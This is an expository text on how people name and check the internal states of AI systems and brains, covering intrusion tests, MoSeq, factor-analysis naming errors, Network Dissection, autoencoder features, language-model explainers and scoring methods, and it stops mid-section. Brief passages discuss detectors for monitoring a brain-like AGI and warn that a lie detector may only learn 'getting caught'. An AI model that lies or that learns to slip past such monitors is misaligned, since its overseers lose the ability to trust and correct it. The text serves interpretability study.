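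An intrusion test has a right answer, so it leaves less room for generosity than the other common method, in which people rate a topic on a three-point scale (*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, 2021). However, a wrong answer may reflect the reader's ignorance. Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns because their early trials demanded too much encyclopaedic knowledge. According to *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026), researchers have rarely, if ever, run word intrusion on specialist collections, partly because human judgements are expensive. A state for a trick in algebraic geometry might look like noise to most people but be obvious to a specialist, so the test needs readers who know the state's subject.

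### What neuroscientists call brain networks

Intrusion tests measure whether a state makes sense to people, but people may still give it different names. Neuroscientists have this problem with large-scale brain networks, which are groups of regions whose activity rises and falls together in scans. *Controversies and progress on standardization of large-scale brain network nomenclature* (Uddin, Betzel and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a 2021 survey in which a committee of specialists showed their colleagues 93 images of such networks, plus seven decoys, and asked them to name each one. Two people independently grouped answers that meant the same thing.

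Agreement was high for three networks. For the best image of each, 97% of respondents wrote "somato" (the network for touch and movement), 93% "default" and 92% "visual". Agreement was much lower for some other images. The most common answer to one was "salience", with 22%, and to another "default mode", with 21%. These percentages are not corrected for chance, and they probably overstate how much the field agrees. Only 77 of the 611 people who answered anything finished, and the 25 images with the least agreement drew an average of 63 answers, compared with 93 for the 25 with the most. Uddin and colleagues suspect that people skipped the images they were unsure about.

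"Default network" was also the most common answer for six of the 25 images with the least agreement. People may write a well-known name when an image looks vaguely familiar. If so, an auditor should be more suspicious of a common name like "negative sentiment" than of an odd, specific one.

The respondents mostly preferred names for what a network supposedly does, such as "salience", to names for where it is, such as "medial fronto-parietal". An earlier proposal had recommended location names because a functional name may fit only some situations and implies a closer link between place and function than the evidence supports. *A network correspondence toolbox for quantitative evaluation of novel neuroimaging results* describes naming in the field as still often ad hoc. For a learned state, the equivalent of a location name is a description of the inputs that activate it. An engineer who names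 a state "framed figure" assumes less about what it does than one who names it "collision avoidance".

### Naming the movements of a mouse

MoSeq (Motion Sequencing) is closely related to the hidden Markov models described earlier, and biologists routinely name its states by hand. Wiltschko, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping Sub-Second Structure in Mouse Behavior*, filmed mice from above with a depth camera and reduced each image to ten numbers. They trained a hidden Markov model on these numbers, in which each state is a short movement instead of a single pose. In mice exploring a round arena, it found about 60 movements, typically lasting a fraction of a second, and 51 of them covered 95% of the frames. Unlike many autoencoder features, these states recur across training runs. Fifteen runs from random starting points gave very similar sets.

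Wiltschko and colleagues named the states last, after watching the three-dimensional clips that the model had assigned to each one. They used descriptions such as "walk", "pause" and "low rear". Other laboratories now follow written instructions. In the Tischfield Lab's protocol, people study several displays of each state, including individual clips and a "crowd movie". In the *Statistical Analysis* guide for Keypoint-MoSeq, a later version of the method, users watch a grid of clips and type a name and an optional short description into a table. It would be better to require the description, since it is the natural place to state the name's scope.

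Some of the states have nothing to do with behaviour. In *Vagal sensory neurons mediate the Bezold–Jarisch reflex and induce syncope*, the mice were attached to an optical cable. After watching the clips, the researchers labelled six states "artefact" because the cable was blocking the camera's view. These states captured a real regularity in the recording. An AI system's states could likewise reflect a smudged lens or the formatting of its training text, and someone who expects every state to be about the world will give those states misleading names.

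Names can also depend too much on the situation in which people saw a state. When Wiltschko and colleagues exposed mice to a fox odour, the mice froze, and the model described the freezing with the same states as ordinary exploration, in different sequences. One run of three motionless states occurred 716 times in 300 minutes with the odour and 17 times in 480 minutes without it. Somebody who had watched only the fox recordings might have named those states "fear", and would then have labelled calmly exploring mice as afraid.

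### The naming fallacy

Psychologists and statisticians have a term for trusting a name like "fear" too much. The *naming fallacy* is the mistake of taking the name of a factor as evidence of what the factor is. It comes from factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many measurements by a few unobserved quantities called factors. With one factor F, the model for each measurement is

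xⱼ = λⱼF + eⱼ

where λⱼ, the loading, is how strongly measurement j depends on the factor and eⱼ is everything specific to that measurement. If all the quantities are on a standard scale, the correlation between two measurements is the product of their loadings. Suppose tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The correlations are then 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42.

The calculation used only the three correlations, so it would be identical if F were years of schooling or practice at taking tests, though a researcher might call this factor "intelligence". *Latent Variables*, an online statistics guide, gives a similar example from neighbourhood data, in which a component that looks like socioeconomic status might only reflect population. F may not be a single quantity at all, because many small causes that each affect several tests can produce the same correlations.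 In *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis*, VanderWeele warns that researchers often treat a factor as one variable with its own effects, though the analysis has not established this.

The fallacy combines two errors: believing that the factor is a single thing with effects, and believing that it is the thing in the name. Experiments can help more with the first error than with the second. Nobody can directly raise F in a person, but engineers can force state 17 on, and when they do, the robot brakes. This shows that state 17 has effects but not what it stands for, because "person in a doorway", "framed figure" and "obstacle ahead" all predict braking. To choose between these names, the engineers have to put the robot in front of a poster or a plain box and see whether the state becomes active.

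MoSeq is an intermediate case. When Wiltschko and colleagues used light at full power to stimulate the motor cortex on one side of a mouse's brain, the mouse made one of two spinning movements on nearly every trial. Neither occurred in normal movement. This is good evidence that the model's states track real changes in behaviour. But the researchers stimulated neurons rather than a state of the model, which only describes the movement that followed, so the experiment can't show that the brain has a corresponding unit.

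Altering a state can also reveal something that its examples don't show, such as the first-letter information in the "short" feature that Chanin and colleagues switched off. With autoencoder features, though, part of the first error remains. Strengthening a feature pushes the network's activations in a direction that the autoencoder learned. A hard enough push in almost any direction will probably change the output, so a real effect doesn't establish that the direction is a unit in the network's own computation.

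## Naming states with sets of labelled examples

A person who names states by hand has to study examples of each one. Labelling the inputs instead can take less work, because the same labels can be reused for any number of states. People mark which concepts are present in each input, run the inputs through the system and record which states are active. A program then measures how much the inputs that activate each state overlap with the inputs that contain each concept, and names the state after the concept that matches best.

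### State 17 on a thousand frames

Suppose the robot's engineers label 1,000 camera frames, 120 of which show a person in a doorway. State 17 is active on 100 frames, including 80 of those 120 (all figures for the robot are invented):

| | Person in a doorway | No person in a doorway | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 17 active | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| State 17 inactive | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

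*Precision* is the share of the state's active frames that contain the concept, here 80/100 = 0.80. Auditors can use it to judge how far to trust the name when the state is active. *Recall* is the share of frames containing the concept on which the state is also active, here 80/120 = 0.67. Auditors can use it to estimate what share of the people in doorways they would find by watching this state. *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the number of frames where both the state and the concept occur divided by the number where at least one does, here 80/(80 + 20 + 40) = 80/140 = 0.57.

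The F1 score, which Chanin and colleagues used for their first-letter features, also combines precision and recall. Here it is 2 × 80/(100 + 120) = 0.73. F1 always equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so the two measures rank names in the same order.

Precision or recall alone can pick the wrong name, as we can see by adding two more concepts to the list:

| Concept | Frames with the concept | State 17 also active | Precision | Recall | IoU |
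|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 400 | 85 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Person in a doorway | 120 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Person in the kitchen doorway | 30 | 28 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

"Person" has the highest precision because it is broad, and "person in the kitchen doorway" has the highest recall because it is narrow. Simple accuracy, the share of frames on which state and label agree, is no better a measure. State 17 gets 0.94 for "person in a doorway", but a state that was never active would get 0.88.

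Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 such measures on neurons in image and language models. In one test they removed half of a concept's labels at random, which made the concept too narrow. In the other they added as many wrong labels, which made it too broad. A good measure's score should fall in both tests. IoU and F1 fell for more than 93% of neurons in each, while precision, recall and accuracy each failed at least one test. (The paper swaps the terms precision and recall as defined above, because it treats the name as a prediction of the state.) A common way to check names is to show people a state's strongest examples and ask whether the name fits. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only what is called precision here, so names that are too broad can pass.

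All these figures also depend on how strong an activation must be to count as active. Lowering the cut-off can only raise recall, but it usually reduces precision.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced this way of naming states for image-recognition networks. They merged five collections of images in which people had already labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. A program added eleven colour names. The resulting list had 1,197 concepts, each with at least ten images.

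A state in these networks has a separate activation for each position on a coarse grid over the image. For each state, Bau and colleagues counted only the top 0.5% of activations across all positions and images as active. They enlarged the grid to the size of the image and calculated the IoU between the active pixels and the pixels labelled with each concept. If the best concept scored above 0.04, they named the state after it.

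Two regions of equal size meet that threshold if they share only about 8% of their area. The threshold is this low partly because the activation cut-off is fixed. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels and the state can be active on only 0.5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.1 even if every active pixel is correct. Bau and colleagues mainly wanted to compare networks, and the networks ranked in the same order at other thresholds. But an auditor relies on individual names, so the log should give the score next to each one.

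People also judged whether the names described the image regions that activated each state most strongly. In the last of five layers checked in a scene-recognition network, they accepted 71% of the names, compared with 91% of names that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, because the list had too few words for simple colours and textures. These percentages cover only states that people had found interpretable. Because people saw only the strongest regions, they could accept names that were too broad.

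Bau and colleagues also tested whether a network's own units are easier to name than random combinations of them. They replaced the 256 states in the last of these layers with random mixtures that carried the same information, and the number of distinct concepts that matched a state fell by 80%. This supports trying to name a system's own units first, at least in image networks.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that only about a quarter of the concepts listed in *Network Dissection* match any state. It adds that a match doesn't show whether the network uses the state for that concept, and that testing this would require removing the state.

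### When there are more states than categories

Linguists have a similar problem with hidden Markov models of text. The model sorts words into numbered states, and researchers want to know how well these correspond to parts of speech. The correspondence varies from model to model, as *Bridging Pre-trained Language Models and Hand-crafted Features for Unsupervised POS Tagging* (2022) notes, so they need a rule for pairing the two. Suppose a model sorts 100 words into four states (invented figures):

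| | Noun | Verb | Adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| State 2 | 20 | 3 | 2 |
| State 3 | 4 | 20 | 1 |
| State 4 | 6 | 1 | 8 |

*Many-to-one* matching gives each state its most common part of speech, even if another state already has it. States 1 and 2 both become "noun", and the names are right for 30 + 20 + 20 + 8 = 78 words. *One-to-one* matching uses each part of speech only once. State 1 becomes "noun", state 3 "verb" and state 4 "adjective". State 2 gets no name, so the number of correctly named words falls to 58.

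The choice of matching method makes a large difference. *Unsupervised Neural Hidden Markov Models* (2016) reports that the same basic model scored 62.5% with many-to-one matching and 41.4% with one-to-one on text from the *Wall Street Journal*. Many-to-one scores are easy to inflate, because a model that gave every word its own state would score 100%. One-to-one scores tend to fall as the number of states grows, according to *Review of Unsupervised POS Tagging and Its Implications on Language Acquisition* (2023).

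Many-to-one matching seems more sensible for an audit, since a system may well have several states for nouns. But if state 1 contained nouns for people and state 2 nouns for tools, and both were named "noun", an auditor reading the log would not know which was active.

### Pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute

In that example, each word belongs to exactly one state. But several features of a sparse autoencoder can be active at once, so a concept may match a group of features better than any single feature. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built such groups for two image models. Their concepts were 312 bird attributes, such as belly pattern, and 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes.

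For each concept, the search starts with the feature that matches best, sets aside the examples that feature has found, and looks for the feature that best matches the rest. It stops when another feature no longer raises the F1 score of the whole group, or at a limit, usually three features. Suppose state 52 of the robot is active on 35 frames where state 17 is inactive, and 32 of these show a person in a doorway. Together, the two states are active on 135 frames, 112 of which show a person in a doorway, so F1 rises from 0.73 to 2 × 112/(135 + 120) = 0.88. An auditor who watched both states would miss 8 of the 120 frames that show a person in a doorway, instead of the 40 missed by watching only state 17.

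Groups consistently matched the labels better than single features. But Klotz and colleagues found that even untrained autoencoders, with random weights, matched the labels better as they got larger, because having more features makes a chance match more likely. The researchers therefore subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. A search of ten million nodes for the best match to a concept should include a similar correction.

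A state can match a concept well but actually be responding to something that usually occurs with it. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. In one pair, a bird's plain breast becomes spotted while its pose and background stay the same. In another, an umbrella disappears from a street scene. After removing failed edits, they had 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs. People checked every scene pair, but a blind recheck suggests that roughly one in ten of the bird pairs may still be faulty.

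If the names are right, the group for "spotted breast" should switch on when the spots appear, and the group for "umbrella" should switch off when the umbrella disappears. Each pair scores +1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if nothing changes. The final score is the average for added attributes minus the average for removed ones. This score was close to zero for untrained autoencoders.

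For trained autoencoders, the two tests sometimes gave conflicting results. With one common design, larger autoencoders matched the bird labels better, but their response to the edited pictures peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. On the scenes, autoencoders whose groups matched the labels better were no more likely to respond correctly to the edits. A high overlap score is therefore a good reason to propose a name, but a test like the one with edited pictures is needed to rule out names of things that merely tend to appear in the same pictures.

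### Training a detector for a chosen concept

An auditor who already knows which concept to look for doesn't have to find a state that matches it. With labelled examples, they can train a detector on the system's activations x₁, x₂, …, usually a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the score is positive on examples with the concept and negative on the others. The detector has a name from the start because somebody chose its concept before training.

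Klotz and colleagues trained such detectors for comparison, and they matched the labels much better than any group of features. The image models evidently contained information about these concepts that the autoencoders had not separated into features. So an auditor who has labels should probably use a detector to find a concept rather than rely on the nearest named state. But a detector can pick up information in the activations that the system never uses, and it doesn't help with an active state that nobody has thought to ask about.

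Byrnes proposes building detectors like these into a brain-like AGI. In his account of the brain, learned circuits he calls Thought Assessors use a person's current thought to predict things such as whether something sweet is coming. Engineers could add others solely for interpretability, such as one for "this thought has something to do with dogs". He suggests 30,000 of them, one for every word in the dictionary. Programmers would use their outputs for debugging and monitoring, but not to shape the system's goals.

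Byrnes calls this "ersatz interpretability" because it answers only questions that somebody chose in advance. Its great advantage is that nobody has to name ten million nodes, because the auditor reads a list of familiar words, whichever nodes produced them. He thinks even ten million assessors might add only 1% to the computation required, though he presents all this as brainstorming.

The labels would be hard to get. Byrnes suggests that people could label videos second by second while the AGI watches them. But those labels describe the video, while the assessor's input is the AGI's thought. If the AGI is thinking about the leash while a dog is on screen, the "dog" assessor learns from a wrong example. And a video of Alice deceiving Bob gives an example of thinking about deception, not of planning to deceive. An assessor trained on such videos might be active when the AGI reads a crime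 novel and inactive when it lies. Byrnes uses the term "first-person problem" for the general difficulty of getting from thoughts about an action to plans to do it, and he has no solution that he expects to work. He adds that the AGI might have to return to labelled videos from time to time so that the assessors keep up with its changing world model.

### Missing, overlapping and rare concepts

A program that matches states to a list can only give them names from that list. Suppose that, besides the 120 frames that show a person in a doorway, 15 of the robot's 1,000 frames show a human figure in a poster or reflection. State 17 is active on 92 of these 135 frames, so "framed figure" would have an IoU of 92/143 = 0.64, better than the 0.57 for "person in a doorway". But if nobody labelled framed figures, the program will choose "person in a doorway", and its respectable score won't show that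 a better name exists. In *Network Dissection*, people had called one state "windows", but the program named it "chequered". In the bird experiments, features that matched "orange upperparts" were also active on birds with orange underparts. A longer list helps, but it can still lack the best name, as Byrnes's dictionary lacks "framed figure".

Labels also can't separate concepts that always occur together. If a warning light is on exactly when somebody stands in a doorway, "person in a doorway" and "warning light" cover the same 120 frames, so they get the same score on every overlap measure. Labelling more frames from the same building would not help. The engineers would have to switch off the light or edit it out of the pictures. Klotz and colleagues found a feature that matched "sports ball", but its four strongest images were all of tennis and one showed no ball. Researchers who pick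 out "reasoning" features by contrasting texts with and without reasoning run the same risk, since the two sets may also differ in wording. The problem may be unavoidable for deception, because people can label only the lies they notice. As Byrnes points out, this makes it hard to tell a detector for lying from a detector for getting caught.

Finding examples of a rare concept requires labelling a very large number of frames. If a concept appears in one frame out of 10,000, people have to look through about a million frames to find 100 examples. With only ten examples, a measured recall of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.14, so the true figure could easily be 0.5 or 0.9. A state is also much more likely to match a rare concept by chance. Suppose a concept appears in two frames out of 1,000, and each of ten million states is active on two random frames. There are 499,500 possible pairs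 of frames, so about 20 states will match the concept perfectly.

Engineers can stage rare events to get enough examples, but then the measured precision no longer applies to ordinary use. Suppose they test a detector on 100 frames with the concept and 100 without. If it is active on 90 of the frames with the concept and 1 of the frames without, its precision is 90/91, or 99%. In a million ordinary frames, 100 of which contain the concept, the same detector would find 90 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so its precision would be less than 1%.

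## Naming states with a language model

A language model can name states without labelled data. Researchers show the model, called the *explainer*, examples that activate a state and ask what they have in common, much as a person naming the state by hand would look for a shared feature. Because the explainer writes names in free text, it can propose "framed figure" even if nobody listed that concept in advance, which a program that matches states to labelled concepts can't do.

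In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to name all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. They scored each name by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activity. Just over 1,000 names, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 out of 1. OpenAI's summary of the work reports that most names scored poorly, that people wrote better ones, and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, report that scores also fell sharply for larger networks. But the method needed no human effort for each neuron, and most later work builds on it.

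### From recordings to a stored name

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source version for sparse autoencoders. The program first runs a language model on 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens, and records when each feature is active. In one autoencoder with 131,000 features, about 15% were never active on this text, so the program had no examples of them to give the explainer. With text closer to the autoencoder's training data, only about 1% were never active. A feature without examples may therefore only need different text.

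The program then picks 40 activating examples for each feature, each 32 tokens long. It puts brackets around the active tokens and lists their strengths after the passage. One worked example in the prompt has brackets around "over the moon", with strengths of 5, 6 and 9 for the three words. Other passages contain marked idioms such as "till the cows come home", and the sample answer is that the feature responds to common idioms that express positive feelings. The brackets show the explainer which few of the 32 tokens mattered. Heat maps serve the same purpose for images. In early results from *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), adding heat maps typically raised the F1 score of the names by about 0.2.

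The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, is told to keep the name short, to ignore uninformative examples and not to list several possible interpretations. Its last line must be an interpretation. These instructions produce names short enough to fit in a log, but they don't allow the explainer to report that it found no name or that a state has two unrelated meanings.

Finally, the program stores the name under the feature's number. Paulo and colleagues released many of their feature names through Neuronpedia, a public website that shows each name next to the feature's activating examples. An auditor should also have a record of the explainer, the prompt and the method for choosing examples, because changing any of these can change the name.

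### Which examples to show

Paulo and colleagues tested such choices on more than 500 features. They gave each name to a second language model, which used it to judge which passages activate the feature and whether the right words were marked in them. Random guessing would be right half the time. Asking the explainer to reason step by step, or hiding the activation strengths from it, changed the typical score by about 0.01 at most. Names by Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher than those by Llama, and both scored about the same as names written by a person.

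It mattered much more whether the explainer saw only the strongest examples or a sample from the whole range of activation strengths. Two features show how much a name can change (the names are shortened):

| Feature | Examples shown | Name | Passages judged correctly | Marked words judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | Strongest only | Buffers that separate or protect things | 74% | 80% |
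| Buffer | Whole range | Separation in space or time, or "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 93% | 95% |
| Food | Strongest only | Food, often leftovers, and eating, serving or storing it | 89% | 89% |
| Food | Whole range | Words near prepositions and articles that show a relationship | 54% | 57% |

Names based only on a feature's strongest examples are often too narrow. The buffer feature's strongest examples all concern buffers, so the explainer describes only buffers, although the television character Buffy also activates the feature. State 17 got too narrow a name for the same reason. A random sample of 40 of its 100 active frames would have included about five of the 12 that showed a poster or a reflection.

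The food feature shows the opposite risk. Its weaker examples apparently made it harder to see a pattern that was clear in the strongest ones, and the explainer gave only a vague statement about grammar. Over all the features, sampling from the whole range gave better names on average. Names written from the strongest examples were better at ruling out passages that don't activate the feature, but they missed more of the passages that do, especially those that activate it only weakly. It would be sensible to write one name from each kind of sample, test both on fresh examples and keep the better one.

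Even random sampling will often miss a rare use. If 1% of a state's activations come from something unusual, the chance that 40 random examples all miss it is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. Some researchers still use only the strongest examples. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), for instance, GPT-5 names each feature from the 15 responses that activate it most.

### Names from a state's effect on the output

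Better sampling can't help if what matters about a state is what it causes. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes a language model produce words associated with reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. They argue that such features may become more common as systems become more capable. To describe which inputs activate a state, the explainer has to approximate all the computation that leads up to it, while the state's effect on the output may remain simple.

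Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, propose two ways to name a feature from its effects. One uses the matrix W_U, with which a language model turns its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If v is the feature's direction in activation space, they calculate

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling before this last step. The entries of w show which tokens the feature promotes or suppresses most directly, and the explainer writes a name from the 50 highest and 50 lowest. The other method is to amplify the feature while the model reads 32 random passages, then give the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

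The two kinds of evidence can complement each other. For example, one feature is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promotes words related to war. Together these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

To test the names, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified a feature and let the model write. They then gave a judge the feature's name and three sets of texts, and asked which set the amplified feature had produced. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. For one group of features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge picked the right set 49% of the time using names based on activating examples and 57% using names based on w. Combining all the evidence raised this to about 66%. Names based on examples were usually better at describing what activates a feature, and combining the evidence improved those descriptions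 too.

They also compared the two kinds of name for 100 features, choosing only names that had passed both tests. The names were similar for 41 features. For 23, the names described different aspects of the feature that made sense together, and for another 23, the output-based name was more general. The names for the remaining 13 had no clear relation. An auditor who saw only one name for each of those 13 would learn either what activates the feature or what it does, but not both.

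Output-based names can also help with states that have no activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that had never been active in Neuronpedia's records and wrote prompts based on the tokens that each one affects. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the model's main stream of activations, but only 9% of those in its MLP layers. In most of the successful cases, a single token was enough. Activation by a single token is weak evidence of what a feature does in ordinary text, but it shows that a feature recorded as never active may only have lacked the right input. This matters most when auditing states that respond to rare situations.

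These methods can only describe effects that the model's vocabulary can express. They may fail for a feature that tracks a word's position in a sentence, and they don't apply directly to a system that produces movements. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also avoids collecting examples, by training a language model to name a feature from its direction alone.

### Several descriptions for one state

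Another way to improve names is to allow each state more than one. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that collects 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a state's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has the explainer describe each cluster separately. For one GPT-2 neuron that earlier work had marked as possibly having a single meaning, the descriptions included quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. If the five descriptions are nearly the same, the state probably has one meaning.

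The score is the chance that a text written to fit a description activates the neuron more than an ordinary text does, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On GPT-2 neurons, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for the single names from Bills and colleagues. But the average of all five was only 0.65, and the best of five still scored 0.68 when random sentences replaced the activating passages, so part of the improvement comes from having five attempts. On autoencoder features from Gemma, the best description scored 0.54, slightly below the 0.58 for the combined names from Gur-Arieh and colleagues. Giving several descriptions therefore seems most useful for states that are polysemantic, and a log should include all of them, because an auditor won't know which one applies at a given moment.

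The passages still come only from the top 1% of activations, so five descriptions can all miss what the weaker activations have in common. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes a related method for image networks. It first crops each picture to the region that activates the neuron, which keeps the background out of the clusters. It also checks the proposed concepts before accepting them.

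### Agents that test their own names

All the explainers so far can use only the evidence they are given. A person would also want to run experiments, for example by standing in front of the robot with a picture frame. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, an agent that can run experiments on image models. MAIA is a language model that can also see images, and it has tools to find the images that activate a neuron most, generate new images and edit existing ones. It proposes a name, runs an experiment, looks at the activations and revises the name. Its descriptions were about as good as those of human experts. *AnyBottle* (2026) also uses this approach and gives its agent at most 25 rounds to reach a conclusion.

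In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a similar agent for describing features in language models. It begins with the ten examples that activate the feature most strongly and writes four hypotheses about what the feature represents. For each hypothesis, it writes a text that should activate the feature, runs it through the model and reads the activation. It then accepts, rejects or revises the hypothesis, or tries another text. After a final review, it combines the accepted hypotheses into one description, which may cover several meanings.

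Experiments can show that a plausible name is wrong. Neuronpedia's name for one feature in the language model Qwen3-4B described negative contractions with "n't". The feature responds to "can't", but it did not activate when SAGE tested two short sentences, one with "won't" and one with "don't".

To compare names, Han and colleagues had a language model write new sentences from each one and counted how many activated the feature to at least half the peak strength seen in its strongest examples. In one layer of GPT-OSS-20b, the share rose from 12% with Neuronpedia's names to 67% with SAGE's. In one layer of Qwen3-4B, it rose only from 12% to 23%. SAGE did better in all 12 layers they tested, but they used only ten features from each. The comparison also favours SAGE, because it improves its names using much the same test.

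This sort of test is much better at correcting names that are too broad than names that are too narrow. If an agent writes sentences to fit the name "n't contractions", it soon writes one that fails to activate the feature. But sentences written to fit "protective buffers" would all activate the buffer feature, so the name would look right. To discover that "Buffy" also activates it, the agent has to test texts that don't fit the name and think to include that one. Starting the agent with examples from the whole range of activations would probably help more than giving it extra rounds.

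### How machine-written names go wrong

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, sorted failures by their cause. Explainers can miss a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix, or a shared context, such as a topic or tone. Or the feature may have no coherent pattern to find. Names that are too broad or too narrow complete the list of errors that an auditor should expect:

| Error | Example | What the auditor wrongly believes |
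|---|---|---|
| Too broad | The name covers all "n't" contractions, but only "can't" activates the feature | The feature will also reveal "won't" |
| Too narrow | The name covers protective buffers, but "Buffy" also activates the feature | The text is about protection |
| Surface pattern missed | The name is about land habitats, but the feature responds to the word "terrestrial" and pieces of it | The model is processing something about habitats |
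| Context missed | The name covers linking verbs such as "is", but the feature is active on them only in certain passages | The feature is active at every "is" |
| No pattern | The examples have nothing in common, but the name is fluent | The feature stands for something |

Han and colleagues renamed the habitat feature, and the linking-verb feature comes from Paulo and colleagues. A language model using the linking-verb feature's name judged the marked words correctly 90% of the time, but whole passages only 43% of the time. A gap like this is a warning sign that the explainer's name for the feature reflects the words but not their context.

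Kim and colleagues asked three interpretability researchers to classify all 16,384 features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, using names from three explainers. The researchers judged 45–51% of the features to be well explained and found no coherent pattern in 43–46%. These shares are rough, because each researcher gave a final category to only about 100 features by hand and a classifier labelled the rest. The classifier's labels agreed poorly with a slower check of 233 features. But all three researchers found that missing patterns were a much more common problem than mistakes by the explainers. If that is right, better explainers and prompts would not fix most of the failures.

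Patternless features are also hard to find automatically. In the slower check, a rule that used only scores classed 58% of them as well explained, while the three researchers correctly identified 67–87%. An explainer that must always write a name will name these features too, and the wording of the name won't show that they have no pattern.

Some failures involve two features whose names both look right. One of the researchers found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another that was active only on "state". The researcher noticed the problem only when comparing the two features' examples side by side. As with feature absorption, a better explainer can't fix this if it sees only one feature at a time.

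### World models that did not learn from text

Nearly all these results come from language models, where the activating examples are already text and the explainer has learned from similar text. A brain-like AGI's world model would learn from cameras, microphones and its own movements, so people would have to convert its examples into a form an explainer can use.

The closest test so far is *Letting the neural code speak*, in which Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) named 643 neurons in two visual areas of the monkey brain: V1, which handles early processing, and V4, which comes later. Each neuron had a "digital twin", a network trained to predict its response to any picture. They used the twins to find, among 1.2 million pictures, the 15 that should activate each neuron most and, for neurons with enough background activity, the 15 that should suppress it most. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a detailed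 caption for each selected picture, then named each neuron from its captions.

To check the names, the researchers generated new pictures from them and adjusted each picture's position, size and rotation. In both areas, the best picture for 96% of neurons produced a predicted response above the 95th percentile of responses to natural pictures. Random pictures adjusted in the same way did so for 8–9% of neurons. Names for what suppresses a neuron worked for 98% of neurons in V4 but only 57% in V1, perhaps because V1 responds to details such as exact angles that people rarely put into words. The real success rate may be lower, because the tests used the digital twins instead of the monkeys, and the twins, captions and generated pictures all rely on models trained on similar images.

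The adjustments were needed because the names often described what a neuron responds to but not where it should appear or at what angle. Lad and colleagues used captions because current models are poor at comparing many pictures at once. But a name can then include only what the captions mention. If the captions for state 17 said "a man near the lifts" and left out the mirror's frame, no explainer could produce the name "framed figure". For movements, captions would also have to preserve timing, or two of the short movements that MoSeq finds in mice might both become "the mouse walks".

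States far from the senses are even harder to name. An explainer could name them only from the names of the states that activate them, so a wrong name near the senses would carry over to every name based on it. The recordings would also have the same problem as Byrnes's labelled videos. If the robot is planning a route through the kitchen while its camera faces a blank wall, the program will save a picture of the wall as an example of what activates "kitchen".

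Output-based naming could partly get around this. Engineers could force a node on and record what the world model then predicts, just as Gur-Arieh and colleagues look at which words a feature promotes. Somebody would still have to describe those predictions in words, and the predictions might be about other unnamed nodes.

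## Scoring a name against the state's activity

The easiest way to check a machine-written name is to compare it with more recordings of the state's activity. A reader who hasn't seen the recordings uses the name to predict when the state will be active, and is scored on how well the predictions match the recordings. With thousands of states, the reader is usually another language model, called the *scorer*.

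### Simulation, detection, fuzzing and embedding

Bills and colleagues introduced the *simulation* score. They gave GPT-4 a neuron's name and a new passage, and asked it how strongly the neuron would respond to each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions p and the true activations a:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² )

The sums run over all tokens in all passages, and ā and p̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions increase exactly linearly with the activations, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Suppose four tokens have activations of 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 5 and 5. The scorer has identified the two active tokens but not which is more active, and r is 0.76. Multiplying every prediction by ten would leave r unchanged, so the name doesn't have to convey the scale of the neuron's activations.

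Simulation is expensive because the scorer needs a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that yes-or-no questions cover most of what matters, since a feature is inactive nearly all the time. They propose several cheaper scores, including these:

- *Detection*: the scorer reads the name and five passages, and decides which of them activate the feature.
- *Fuzzing*: each passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the name. In activating passages the marks are on tokens that activate the feature.
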